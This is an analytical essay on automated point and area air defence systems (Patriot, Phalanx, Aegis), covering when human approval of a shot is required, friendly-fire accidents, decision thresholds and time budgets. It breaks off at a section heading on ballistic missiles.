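# Automated point defence and friendly aircraft: when a person should have to authorise the shot

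## From radar contact to shot: the steps and the terms

Automated air defence systems can detect an incoming object by radar, identify its type and fire on it with little or no action by their crews. Armed forces adopted them because some missiles arrive before a person can decide whether to shoot. These systems have also destroyed friendly aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Shooting one's own or allied forces by mistake is called fratricide or friendly fire.

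A radar shows an object closing on a battery, and the battery's computer classifies it as a missile. If the computer is right, the crew may have only seconds to shoot it down. But the object may be an allied jet on its way home. Should the system fire unless someone stops it, or wait until someone approves?

Air defences still shoot down friendly aircraft by mistake. Britzky, Regan and colleagues (2026), in *Three US fighter jets accidentally shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses*, reported that Kuwait shot down three US F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The report did not identify the weapon or its operating mode, and investigators had not yet established the cause, so the case is not evidence that automation was responsible.

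### The engagement sequence

Two accounts of Patriot together describe the steps from radar contact to shot. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a US Army manual, was written before the current PAC-3 missile arrived. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on the system in the late 1970s. Other air defence systems use different equipment but do much the same jobs in much the same order.

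The first step is detection. The radar searches part of the sky for contacts, which are echoes strong enough to count as detections. The crew can direct the search from the control station but can do little else at this stage, because nobody can intervene over an object that the radar has missed.

The computer then uses repeated echoes to build a track, its running record of one object's position, speed, height and heading. Every later step relies on the track, which may not match the object. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, drew attention to "ghosting", the appearance of fictitious targets on Patriot crews' displays. An operator who suspects a ghost can look for the same object on another radar, if there is one and there is time.

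Classification is the step in which the system labels a track as a kind of object, such as an aircraft or a missile, mostly from how the object moves. The two labels that matter most for friendly aircraft are tactical ballistic missile and anti-radiation missile. A tactical ballistic missile is a short-range missile that is boosted by its motor and then falls on its target along a predictable arc. An anti-radiation missile homes on radar emissions, so it threatens the air defence battery itself. The crew can question the label. According to Hawley, the Army has taught trainees since 2003 how to query the system to confirm or reject its result, which implies that earlier crews had less practice at this.

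Identification means deciding whether the object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. One input is IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Others are the routes and heights that commanders have assigned to returning aircraft, and reports from other radars or airborne warning planes. In Bertuccelli's outline of a Patriot crew, the tactical control officer does this job, and an assistant helps interpret the track and fires the missile. A correct IFF reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because transponders fail and crews set wrong codes.

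An early mistake can do a lot of damage here because missiles carry no transponder. Once the computer has classified a jet as a missile, the missing IFF reply seems to confirm the classification, when it should be a warning sign.

The computer next ranks the hostile tracks by the danger they pose to what the battery is defending, which sets the order of engagement. The ranking hardly matters when one aircraft is in the sky, but in a saturation attack, when more weapons arrive at once than the defenders can handle one by one, it determines which tracks the crew looks at and which it never gets to.

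Authorisation is the step at which a person, or the system's settings, turns a hostile track into a target. The rules of engagement govern this step. They are the orders that set out who may fire, at what and under which conditions. US practice divides the power to act into three parts. Identification authority is the power to declare whose object it is, commit authority is the power to have a unit prepare an engagement, and engagement authority is the power to have it fire. Different people can hold these powers. Commanders can also assign engagement authority by type of target, typically to a higher headquarters for aircraft and to the battery for ballistic missiles. Misclassifying an aircraft as a ballistic missile can therefore move the decision to people with a narrower view of the sky.

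The control station's computer sends a launch command to a chosen launcher over a fibre-optic cable or a radio link. The radar picks up the outgoing missile and opens a two-way data link with it. The computer steers the missile close to the target, and the missile's own seeker takes over for the final approach. The crew can follow the flight and, as Hawley notes, can abort the missile before it reaches the target. The seeker homes on an object that it finds in the right place and does not repeat the identification, so it will not correct a mistaken one.

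The person who authorises a shot comes late in the sequence and mostly sees the symbol, label and rank that earlier steps produced. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such output without checking it against other evidence. Hawley lists unwarranted reliance on the system as a major contributor to the losses of 2003.

### Approval, veto and activation

A person can stand in three different places in this sequence.

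In the position of approval, a person must approve each particular shot before the system can fire it. This is human authorisation in the strict sense. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, for example, the system prepares the shot and then waits for a person to approve it. Engineers describe such a person as "in the loop", and Bertuccelli uses the term "management by consent".

A person with a veto watches the system work and can stop it. In automatic mode, the system fires unless that person intervenes, an arrangement usually called "on the loop" or "management by exception". A veto is a form of human control over the shot, but it is not authorisation, because the system can fire without anyone's agreement.

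The third position is activation. A person decides only to have the system on at a given place for a given period, and the computer takes the individual shots. Hawley's example is Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that operated briefly in the 1970s. Its crew needed permission to start the engagement, after which the computer more or less fought the battle alone. Activation can be a careful human decision, but it covers an area and a period, and nobody judges the particular object that the system destroys.

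What separates approval from veto is the meaning of silence. An operator may say nothing because he is content, because he is unsure, because he is looking at another track or because his radio has failed. Under approval, each of these silences means "do not fire". Under a veto each of them means "fire". The same tired operator, making the same slip, lets a missile through in one mode and shoots down a colleague in the other. (Under activation his silence changes nothing.)

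These positions describe the design, but practice can drift from it. A veto is useful only if the person can notice an error and act on it before the missile reaches its target. Hawley concludes after 35 years that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to. An operator who approves every shot by reflex likewise adds no check, even though the system requires his approval.

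A single battery can also use different positions for different types of target. Hawley describes Patriot units in 2003 whose automatic mode was set for tactical ballistic missiles. With such a setting, the system may fire by itself on a track labelled as a ballistic missile, but a person must still authorise a shot at a track labelled as an aircraft. Whether anyone has to approve the shot then depends on the computer's classification. This is awkward because a wrong classification is one of the errors one would want a person to catch.

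### Point defence, area defence and why Patriot belongs here

Point defence protects one ship, base or battery against what is coming directly at it. Area defence covers a wide region and whatever lies within it. The difference affects authorisation because a point defender usually has a smaller time budget, meaning the seconds between detecting a threat and the last moment at which firing can still stop it. A point defender also has a simpler judgement to make, because an object heading straight for the ship is suspicious for that reason alone. An area defender may see a threat sooner, but friendly aircraft fly through its airspace all day.

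Military usage is less neat than this. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding doctrine paper, defines point defence by what is protected, and one of its examples is a surface-to-air missile unit guarding an airfield. By that definition, any long-range system could do point defence if a commander put it in the right place. Yet the paper treats Patriot as a theatre-wide asset and lists the ship's gun Phalanx among the tactical systems that individual services normally run themselves. In the Army manual, too, Patriot's mission is to protect critical assets and manoeuvre forces, which extends well beyond the battery itself.

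Patriot's purpose is therefore area defence, but it belongs in a discussion of point defence because it also has to defend itself. Its radar transmissions make it a target for anti-radiation missiles, and a battery facing one is in the same position as a ship under attack. Hawley describes the shot that destroyed the Tornado as a permissible act of self-defence against a track that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile.

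Patriot is also a useful case because it defends against ballistic missiles. Hawley, who is critical of the automatic mode, considers these engagements too complex and too short for a person to take part directly in each step, and thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary when many missiles arrive at once. Patriot therefore faces both missiles fast enough to justify automatic fire and crowded airspace that makes automatic fire dangerous, often on the same day. There is also a practical reason to study Patriot, since its failures are unusually well documented.

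### The two errors

A defender can go wrong by shooting a friend or by letting a real missile through, and both errors come from the same decision on the same uncertain evidence. If the crew fires only when it is very sure, it will shoot fewer friends, but some missiles will arrive before it decides. If it fires on weaker evidence, it will stop more missiles but shoot more friends. Bertuccelli uses signal detection theory, the standard tool for such problems, which separates the quality of the evidence from the threshold at which someone acts on it.

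A little arithmetic, much simpler than the full theory, shows how strongly the threshold depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a missile, *F* the lives lost if the crew shoots down a friend and *M* the lives lost if it lets a missile through. Assume for the moment that a shot always hits. Holding fire then costs *pM* lives on average, and firing costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Firing is the less costly choice when

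*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Bertuccelli estimates that shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people, while missing a missile could kill thousands. With *F* = 10 and *M* = 1,000, the threshold is about 1 per cent. A crew that applied these figures directly would fire even on an object that was almost certainly friendly.

That result is a reason to doubt the figures, or at least to doubt that they apply everywhere. A missile with a chemical warhead might kill thousands if it landed on a crowded place. An anti-radiation missile threatens the people near the radar it is aimed at, and if ten of them would die, *M* equals *F* and the threshold rises to 50 per cent. The threshold also depends on the chance that the interceptor hits, because a miss saves nobody. With a hit rate of one half against missiles, the 1 per cent threshold becomes 2 per cent, and as the hit rate approaches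 zero there is no case for firing. The value of *p* depends on how many friendly aircraft and how many missiles are in the air, which a crew inside a windowless shelter may judge badly. Bertuccelli doubted that the theory fully described real Patriot crews, who did not seem to raise their threshold or lose trust in the system after false targets had appeared.

Changing who must approve a shot also moves the threshold. After the second loss of 2003, the US Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made another fratricide less likely, but Hawley judged that it also effectively took Patriot out of action, because a ballistic missile would often have arrived before permission did. No more ballistic missiles came, so his judgement was never tested.

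The trade-off holds only while the evidence stays the same, because better evidence can reduce both errors together. Some of the work on Patriot has aimed at that. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, listed better combat identification and changes to the IFF interrogator among the purposes of an upgrade it assessed in 2018. In another assessment, DOT&E asked the Army to fly a test against an anti-radiation missile target to validate its models and simulations, and to try Patriot in exercises with large numbers of different aircraft. More time would also improve the evidence, since a track that looks like a missile for two seconds may look like a jet after ten, but a crew can wait only as long as its time budget allows.

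## How automatic fire works in Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis

A crew with a few seconds to act has no time to work out how sure it must be before it fires, so designers and commanders mostly decide this earlier, when they build the system and set it up. In Phalanx, a gun that defends ships, the designers decided nearly all of it. Patriot's designers let the crew choose between two modes. Aegis, the combat system that links the radars, computers and weapons of American cruisers and destroyers, lets the crew write its own conditions for firing. Whether a system fires on a friendly jet that strays too close may therefore depend on a fixed test, the mode the crew chose, or a rule the crew wrote in advance. The three systems differ a good deal in how likely a person is to catch a mistake.

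### Phalanx: a gun that tests movement

Phalanx is a rotary 20 mm cannon on a mount that also carries its own radars and computer. It is mainly used against sea-skimming cruise missiles that have got through a ship's outer defences. The US Navy wanted responses faster than a person can manage, as Kunstmann (2025) noted in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article from the Navy's weapons centre at Dahlgren. The gun underwent operational tests aboard the USS Bigelow in 1977 and entered production in 1978.

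*Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an old Department of Defense fact file, lists the jobs that a single Phalanx mount does and that separate systems would normally share: search, detection, threat evaluation, acquisition, tracking, firing, target destruction, kill assessment and ceasing fire. The list covers most of the engagement sequence but does not include identification.

The system uses two radars, one to search and one to track. According to a product brochure from General Dynamics (2024), both operate in the Ku band, a range of short wavelengths that allows a small antenna to form a narrow beam. The search radar sweeps the surroundings and filters out echoes from stationary objects. When it finds an object worth following, the track radar takes over. To produce a track precise enough to aim a gun, the track radar measures the object's closing speed from the frequency shift of the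 echo and finds its direction by comparing a single returning pulse across several beams.

The computer then tests the track. In the usual public description, the object must be coming closer, its path must be able to bring it to the ship, and its speed must lie between a lower and an upper limit. The heading test is easiest to see as geometry. If an object is at distance *R*, and its course is off the direct line to the ship by an angle *θ*, then on a straight course it will pass the ship at a distance

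*d* = *R* sin *θ*.

An object 5 kilometres away whose course is 2 degrees off the line to the ship will pass within about 175 metres of it. At 20 degrees, it will pass 1.7 kilometres away. The real program must be more complicated, because missiles turn, but no refinement of the geometry would show whether the object is friendly. A friendly jet flying low and fast straight at the ship moves much as an enemy jet would, and Phalanx is meant to shoot at enemy jets as well as missiles.

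An IFF query could separate the two, but Phalanx does not seem able to make one. The General Dynamics specification lists two radars and an infrared imager as the mount's sensors, but no IFF interrogator. That is good evidence that the mount has none, but weaker evidence that the gun fires without IFF data from elsewhere on the ship. Some American ships have a Ship Self-Defense System, which combines IFF replies with tracks from several radars and has Phalanx among its weapons, so the IFF reply may well affect whether the gun fires on those ships. A Phalanx working alone in automatic mode can use only the object's movement.

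Once Phalanx opens fire, its track radar follows the shells as well as the target. The system measures how far the shells are passing from the target and shifts its aim to reduce the gap. This "closed loop" was the main technical novelty of the design. An ordinary gun system fires where it predicts the target will be and relies on that prediction. If each Phalanx correction halved the miss, shells that first passed 8 metres from the target would pass 1 metre from it after three corrections. The halving is an invented figure, and the true fraction will depend on range and on how the target manoeuvres. Each correction has to wait for shells to reach the target, which takes about a second per kilometre.

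The loop makes the gun accurate by correcting its aim, but it does not identify the target, so it works as efficiently against a friendly aircraft as against a missile.

The crew controls the gun mostly through settings it chooses beforehand. Operators use a panel near the mount or another in the combat information centre, the room from which officers direct the ship in combat. They can adjust the speed limits within the range the system allows, and they choose between two main modes. In automatic mode, the computer picks out the threat, engages it and judges whether it has destroyed it. The other mode is called "manual", although a Patriot crew would call it semi-automatic, because the computer still finds, tracks and evaluates the target. It then gives a "recommend fire" indication, and the operator fires.

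In automatic mode the crew can still veto an engagement, but with a gun they have very little time to do so. Phalanx fires either 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute, which means 50 or 75 rounds in the one second an operator might take to react. At those rates its 1,550-round magazine would last 31 or 21 seconds of continuous fire. The crew also can't stop shells already fired, whereas a Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight.

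### Three Phalanx accidents

Phalanx has hit friendly forces at least three times. The public evidence on whether the machine or a person was at fault is good in one case, fair in another and poor in the oldest.

In October 1989 two American amphibious ships, USS El Paso and USS Iwo Jima, were on a gunnery exercise about 80 miles south-east of Norfolk, Virginia. Fire from El Paso's Phalanx struck Iwo Jima, killing her navigator and injuring another sailor. The Navy's first public account reported this but gave neither the gun's mode nor a cause. In a version often repeated since, the gun destroyed its target drone and then fired again at the falling wreckage, with Iwo Jima behind it. If that is right, the gun was probably in automatic mode and the fault lay in how it determined whether a target had been destroyed. But the Navy's account at the time did not include this version, and it would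 be unwise to rely on it much.

The Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of an investigation into veterans' exposure to depleted uranium, describes the second accident, which happened off the Kuwaiti island of Faylakah on 25 February 1991. American and British warships were shelling Iraqi positions when an Iraqi shore battery launched a Silkworm anti-ship missile, which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down. During the engagement, the battleship USS Missouri fired chaff, a cloud of reflective material that draws radar-guided missiles away from a ship. The frigate USS Jarrett was two or three miles away. Its Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff, and Missouri was on the far side of it. The battleship's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the ship. Most had spent their energy and bounced off, but one went through thin metal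 and across an empty guest berth, and nobody was hurt.

The investigators attributed this to a malfunction but did not say what had malfunctioned, and their wording ("For some reason") suggests that they did not know. Chaff slows down quickly and then drifts on the wind, so a gun that rejects slow objects should ignore it. The speed test may have failed, or the radar may have picked up the chaff just after launch, when it was still moving fast, in which case the gun may have worked as designed. Either way, no one aboard Jarrett ordered that burst. Someone did decide to have the gun in automatic mode with a battleship within range, which was reasonable with a real missile in the air.

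IFF would have been no use here, because Jarrett's gun was firing at something else and Missouri, a friendly ship, was behind it. An operator who had to approve the burst could have prevented the damage only if he had known what lay beyond the target.

The third accident is the only one of the three in which Phalanx shot down a friendly aircraft. On 4 June 1996, during a large naval exercise in the Pacific, a US Navy A-6E attack jet was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri. The jet flew past at 700 feet and 340 knots in clear weather. Yugiri's crew was supposed to identify the jet first, then find the target behind it and open fire, but the gun locked on to the jet instead. The jet's engines caught fire, it began to spin, and both men ejected. A boat from Yugiri picked them up within minutes. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives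 the fullest available account, though it is journalism and not an inquiry report.

The first explanation was a mechanical failure in the gun, but investigators later concluded that human error caused the accident. The War Zone does not report which mode the gun was in, so it is unclear whether requiring approval would have helped. Human involvement did not prevent the accident, even though the crew knew that a friendly jet would come past, roughly when, and from which side.

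The seriousness of the error depends on how far the target was behind the jet, which officials disputed. American officials put the distance at about 2.5 miles, while a Japanese defence official put it at 100 metres. At 340 knots a jet covers 2.5 miles in about 23 seconds and 100 metres in little more than half a second. If the American figure is right, the crew had ample time to let the aircraft pass. If the Japanese figure is right, the crew and the gun had to separate two objects that were very close together, and whoever planned the exercise would be as much at fault. The American figure looks more plausible for a live-fire exercise, since few aircrews would agree to tow a target on a 100-metre cable.

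Later versions of the Phalanx gun have cameras aligned with the barrels. The War Zone describes these as a visual form of IFF, which stretches the term because a camera doesn't send a coded signal for the aircraft to answer. The camera picture helps if a person has time to look at it and the weather is clear enough.

In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, apparently by mistake, and killed 37 sailors. Their families and the ship's captain sued General Dynamics, claiming that Phalanx had a defective design and that the company had deceived the Pentagon about the gun's reliability. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the Secretary of the Navy ended the suit in 1990 by invoking the state secrets privilege, which allows the government to stop proceedings that would reveal military secrets. No court tested the claims, so the case did not produce records that might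 have filled some of the gaps about how reliable the gun was. A close-in gun can also fail by not stopping a missile, and on Stark that failure killed far more people than the three accidents together.

Three accidents are too few to say much about automatic fire. Nobody has published how many hours these guns spend in automatic mode near friendly ships and aircraft, so the accident rate is unknown. None of the three clearly shows Phalanx mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile without human intervention. The evidence for that kind of error comes from Patriot.

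### Patriot: two modes and an inherited logic

Hawley describes Patriot's semi-automatic mode as slightly more automated than Hawk, the missile system that came before Patriot. The computer gives the operator more help with the engagement, but the operator still authorises each shot.

An engineer at one of Patriot's main contractors told Hawley that the contractor had adapted the rules for automatic engagements from Safeguard, the American system against nuclear missiles. Hawley says Patriot had an automatic mode because the logic was available and because some Cold War situations might have called for a mostly automated air defence.

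Safeguard had a much simpler sky to deal with than Patriot. Its task was to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where no allied jets fly. The firing threshold is *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the aircrew lost to a mistaken shot and *M* is the lives lost to a missed missile. For Safeguard, *F* was close to zero and *M* was enormous, so it made sense to fire at almost anything that behaved like a warhead. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, decoys, clutter and interference, so *F* is no longer zero and *p*, the chance of a real missile, is harder to judge. Patriot was using logic that suited Safeguard's low threshold when its own threshold should have been higher.

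A crew could have compensated for this if the automatic mode had offered ways to adjust it, but in Hawley's judgement it offered few. He calls it "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" that lacked "decision leverage points", meaning places where an operator can influence the engagement logic while it is running. An operator might want the system to fire on ballistic missiles but wait for approval before firing on anything on the route that returning jets use, or on any track that only one radar detects. Without such controls, the operator can leave the mode on, turn it off, or try to stop individual shots as they happen.

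Patriot units could limit the automatic mode to ballistic missiles, but that limit depended entirely on how the computer classified each target. Commanders in 2003 wanted a chance to check targets before firing, so they improvised by keeping their launchers on standby while the automatic mode stayed on. Returning a launcher to ready therefore amounted to an order to fire.

Before Patriot entered service in January 1984, some officers wanted automatic to be its preferred mode. Hawley's early studies suggested that it should not be, at least against ordinary aircraft, because the engagement rules were "brittle", meaning that they worked well in the situations their designers had in mind but badly in unusual or ambiguous ones. The Army's first guidance therefore told units not to use the automatic mode.

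From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to give it a limited ability against short-range ballistic missiles. These engagements needed more automation than the semi-automatic mode could provide, and Patriot had no intermediate mode, so crews switched to automatic. They used it against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army was very pleased with the results. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports from that war of near misses with friendly aircraft, which he blames on classification and identification errors in automatic mode. Each report is weak evidence on its own, but they may have merited investigation before the Army made automatic fire routine.

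*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews how well the Army had fitted the system to the soldiers who ran it. It reports that over some 25 years the main way of controlling Patriot moved "by degrees" from manual operation to the supervision of automatic processes, as engineers added functions to cope with new threats. This is in some tension with Hawley's later account, which stresses a sharp break between the two modes, but both can be true. The design separated the modes from the start, and crews gradually came to rely more on the automatic one, which the first guidance had told them to avoid.

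Hawley calls this drift "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operators. He says Patriot's developers paid little attention to what those remaining tasks were or whether a person could reasonably do them. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, which was the most important fact about the automatic mode for a crew deciding whether to use it. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and training and procedures did not cover it, so many crews continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

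Hawley is almost the only public witness on several of these points, and the connection with Safeguard rests on one engineer's answer to his question. He also has a stake in the story, since he warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper and it took little notice. But the main criticism does not depend on where the logic came from. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot after the 2003 losses and recommended in 2004 that it move towards "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy", with operators able to see and control the engagement process. Hawley quotes that recommendation from an unclassified extract, and the full report is secret. The Board recommended much the same remedy as he had, though perhaps from much of the same evidence.

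### Aegis: conditions written in advance

Aegis crews have more ways to control the automation than Patriot crews had. Before or during a patrol, the crew can write "doctrine statements", which are rules for the ship's computer. Each statement sets conditions on a track's speed, height, range, direction or identification, and an action to take if the track meets them. The action may be to alert an operator, recommend an engagement or fire. The crew can switch statements on and off as the situation changes.

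An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a captain expects sea-skimming missiles from the east and friendly jets from the south. The crew might write a statement under which the ship fires at a track that

- bears between north-east and south-east,
- flies lower than 50 metres,
- closes faster than 250 metres per second, and
- gives no valid IFF reply.

A track has to meet all four conditions, so a jet would become a target only if it were very low, very fast, in the eastern sector and not responding to IFF. With Patriot's automatic switch, one wrong label is enough to make a jet a target.

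If a friendly jet had a one in ten chance of meeting each of the four conditions for automatic fire, and those chances were independent, it would have a one in ten thousand chance of meeting all four. But they are unlikely to be independent. Damage to a jet may cause it to return low, fast, off its planned route and with a dead transponder. In the worst case, a jet that meets one condition meets them all, and the chance is closer to one in ten. The benefit of adding conditions therefore depends on whether each would identify friendly aircraft that the others miss, which a crew can't tell from the number of conditions.

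The logic also runs in the opposite direction when a ship has several statements active. Within one statement, every added condition shrinks the set of tracks that the ship will fire on. Every added statement enlarges it, because a track needs to satisfy only one of them. If *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on are the sets of tracks that satisfy each firing statement, the ship will fire on anything in

*S*₁ ∪ *S*₂ ∪ *S*₃ ∪ …

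A careful statement for the east does not protect a jet that fits a loose one written for another purpose. Somebody has to check all the statements against the aircraft expected that day, and check them again when the flying programme changes.

The captain in the example protects his jets by not allowing automatic fire in the southern sector, but this means the ship can't fire at a missile from the south until a person approves the shot. The trade-off between the two errors is the same as before, but these conditions let the crew make it separately for each sector and target, whereas a single switch makes it once for the whole sky.

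The crew must approve the shot if a rule ends in a recommendation, but if it ends in firing, the crew's control is limited to the earlier decision to activate the rule and a veto. A ship can have both kinds of rule active at once for different tracks. The Ship Self-Defense System, used on American ships without Aegis, has a similar range of automation. It can display a "recommend engage" message for the crew, or it can fire the weapons, jam the enemy's radar and launch decoys by itself.

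Written conditions have an advantage over a hurried operator's judgement because people can draft them without time pressure, argue over them and test them on recorded tracks. But whoever writes a statement is deciding about a type of track, hours or days ahead, without having seen the particular object that will meet the conditions. What Hawley says of brittle rules applies here too, except that the crew wrote these rules and has at least a chance to know where they are weak. Even a well-drafted statement will give the wrong answer if the system has the wrong height for a track or has mixed up two aircraft.

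A ship may also carry more than one automatic weapon, each with its own criteria for a threat. Kunstmann explains that the Navy designed Phalanx to stand alone and had it at sea before Aegis was fully operational. Engineers have since worked to let the gun communicate and coordinate with Aegis, but the Aegis programme director still values having an "independent" defence system. That independence helps if a missile hit has knocked out the main radar. But it could put a friendly jet at risk even when careful doctrine statements govern the ship's missiles, because a gun on the same deck, if it is in automatic mode and running by itself, checks only how a target moves.

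An Aegis ship can also be dangerous when a person decides to fire. The Aegis cruisers USS Vincennes, in 1988, and USS Gettysburg, in 2024, both shot down aircraft that they should not have, and in each case a person made the decision.

### Slow targets and drones

All of these systems were given automatic fire because missiles are fast, but many drones are slow. The Navy faced a similar problem well before the current wave of drones, when it wanted Phalanx to deal with small boats, helicopters and light aircraft. The Block 1B upgrade added an infrared camera to find low, slow or hovering targets by day or night. Phalanx engages missiles and ordinary aircraft automatically, but the Block 1B system for boats, helicopters and small aircraft has a person in the loop.

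That division is sensible because a slow object leaves more time for a decision and is harder to identify from its movement. An object approaching a ship at 300 metres per second, just above the waves, is very probably a weapon. One approaching at 40 metres per second may be an attack drone, a friendly drone, a rescue helicopter or a light aircraft whose pilot is lost.

By September 2025 the Navy had adapted Phalanx into a land-based defence against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs, and into SeaRAM, which keeps the radar and camera but replaces the gun with a launcher for longer-range missiles. Kunstmann adds that the mount also serves as a platform for laser weapons. She does not say who authorises the shot in any of these versions, which is the detail that matters for friendly aircraft. Friendly pilots take off and land all day around a gun that guards an air base, while a frigate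 on the open sea may see no friendly aircraft for hours.

If the friendly object is a drone, a mistaken shot kills nobody on board, so *F* drops to nearly zero and the case for firing early becomes strong. Many small drones carry no transponder, so a missing IFF reply is even weaker evidence that a drone is hostile than it is for an aircraft. Automatic fire against drones carries little risk of fratricide, but only if the tracks really are drones. If the system labels a light aircraft or helicopter as a drone, it will treat the target as unmanned, and the crew will be in the same position as the crew of a jet that Patriot has labelled as a missile.

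## How much time a person has to decide

Armed forces accept automatic fire near their own aircraft mainly because it is faster. For a person to approve a shot, they have to notice the track, look at it, decide and press a button. If that takes longer than the time available, requiring approval has the same effect as ordering the crew not to fire. It protects friendly aircraft, but no better than switching the weapon off would, and the missile hits the ship.

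This argument is sound when approval takes longer than the time available. How often that happens depends on how far away the defender first detects the threat, how fast it is approaching and how many others are coming with it.

### The budget against a sea-skimming missile

A missile that flies just above the waves spends most of its flight below the horizon, where a ship's radar can't see it. Allowing for the slight downward bending of radar waves in the atmosphere, the distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see a target is about

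*D* = 4.12 (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂),

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. A radar 20 metres above the sea can first see a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 27.6 kilometres away.

The crew can't use all the time that the missile takes to cover this distance. The interceptor has to meet the missile some way out, because the wreckage of a missile that breaks up too close will carry on into the ship. Call the closest acceptable distance *K*, the missile's speed *v* and the interceptor's speed *u*. The missile reaches *K* after (*D* − *K*)/*v* seconds. The interceptor needs *K*/*u* seconds to get there, so it must leave that much earlier. The system also needs some processing time, *c*, to build a track, label it and prepare the launcher. The time left for a person is

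*T* = (*D* − *K*)/*v* − *K*/*u* − *c*.

If *K* is 2 kilometres and the interceptor flies at 900 metres per second, the crew has about 83 seconds against a missile flying at 300 metres per second and about 34 seconds against one flying at 700, before processing time is subtracted. These inputs do not describe any particular weapon. The results assume that the radar detects the missile as soon as it clears the horizon, which waves and weather can prevent.

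Changing one input at a time shows what the budget is most sensitive to. The last column assumes that each approval takes 10 seconds.

| Situation | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 700 m/s | Approvals possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen at the horizon | 83 s | 34 s | 8 or 3 |
| Radar twice as high | 109 s | 45 s | 10 or 4 |
| Time kept for a second interceptor | 74 s | 22 s | 7 or 2 |
| First seen at 10 km | 24 s | 9 s | 2 or 0 |
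| First seen at 2 km | 7 s to impact | 3 s to impact | 0 |

Late detection reduces the time to decide more than anything else. A radar on an aircraft 3,000 metres up could detect the same missile from about 235 kilometres, some 13 minutes before the slower missile would reach the ship. The time a person has therefore depends partly on whether commanders have such an aircraft in the air that day.

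The row with a second interceptor allows 5 seconds for the system to detect that the first has missed, after which it fires again without further approval. If the crew had to approve the second launch separately, and took another 10 seconds to do so, they would have about 4 seconds to make the first decision against the faster missile. The time they have to decide therefore depends greatly on whether one approval covers a single launch or every launch needed against one target.

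Approval is hardest to fit in at the last layer of defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* described Phalanx as a gun for missiles that come within about a mile of the ship. A missile covers that mile in about 5 seconds at the lower speed and little more than 2 at the higher, and the gun needs part of that time to hit the missile. An operator could approve a shot that quickly only by reflex, so requiring approval would provide no check.

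### Several threats at once

When several missiles clear the horizon together, one person has to decide on all of them in the same short period. At 10 seconds per approval, that person can deal with about eight of the slower missiles in 83 seconds. If every shot needs approval, the system can't fire at a ninth because there is no time left to approve it.

More operators could divide the sky between them, but two of them might deal with the same track while nobody deals with another. One approval could also cover a group, such as every fast track from a given direction. But then nobody would judge each object, and the approval to fire would cover any friendly jet in the group as well as the missiles. Hawley thinks a saturation attack could overwhelm operators who are "too closely on-the-loop", meaning they trust the automation too little to let it act in time. He blames the losses of 2003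 on the opposite problem, too much trust.

Official counts from recent fighting show how many weapons arrive, but seldom how close together. UA.News' *Air Defense Forces Shot Down 161 Russian Drones Overnight* (2026) reports that Russia launched 186 drones at Ukraine over fourteen hours on the night of 21–22 November 2026. That is an average of one every four and a half minutes, across a whole country with many crews. The Ukrainian Air Force said its defences stopped 161, but drones still struck 18 locations. At sea, Task & Purpose described a Houthi attack with twelve drones and two cruise missiles over ten hours, or one weapon every 43 minutes. If weapons arrived at such even intervals, a person would have time to approve every shot. But attackers can bunch them, and a crew can be overwhelmed in the busiest minute, which a nightly total doesn't show.

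In a mixed raid, a slow drone may leave a crew several minutes to decide, but it can also hold the crew's attention while a much faster missile arrives. CENTCOM (2024), the American military command for the Middle East, reported that two destroyers had defeated three ballistic missiles, three drones and a cruise missile on 30 November and 1 December 2024, without damage. In Ukraine on 26 November 2026, ballistic missiles arrived with 113 drones, and the defenders stopped 87 of the drones, according to UNN's *Russian Federation attacked Ukraine with ballistic missiles; 87 of 113 drones neutralized* (2026).

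Slow drones also make up a shrinking share of attacks. Of the 163 drones in a raid on the night of 10–11 November, 91 had jet engines, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Air defense downs or suppresses 130 of 163 Russian drones*. Nearly 60 per cent of the more than 1,900 drones counted on 22–28 November were jet-powered, according to Ukrainian General Staff figures in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The defenders stopped 77.4 per cent of the jet-powered drones and 91 per cent of the rest, so a jet-powered drone was about two and a half times as likely to get through.

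We would expect that gap if the speed argument were right, but it is weak evidence about the effect of human approval. A faster drone is also harder for a gun or an interceptor to hit after the crew decides to fire, and the slower group included decoys. The figures come from one side in a war and do not separate shots that came too late from shots that missed.

### Why ballistic missiles strain approval

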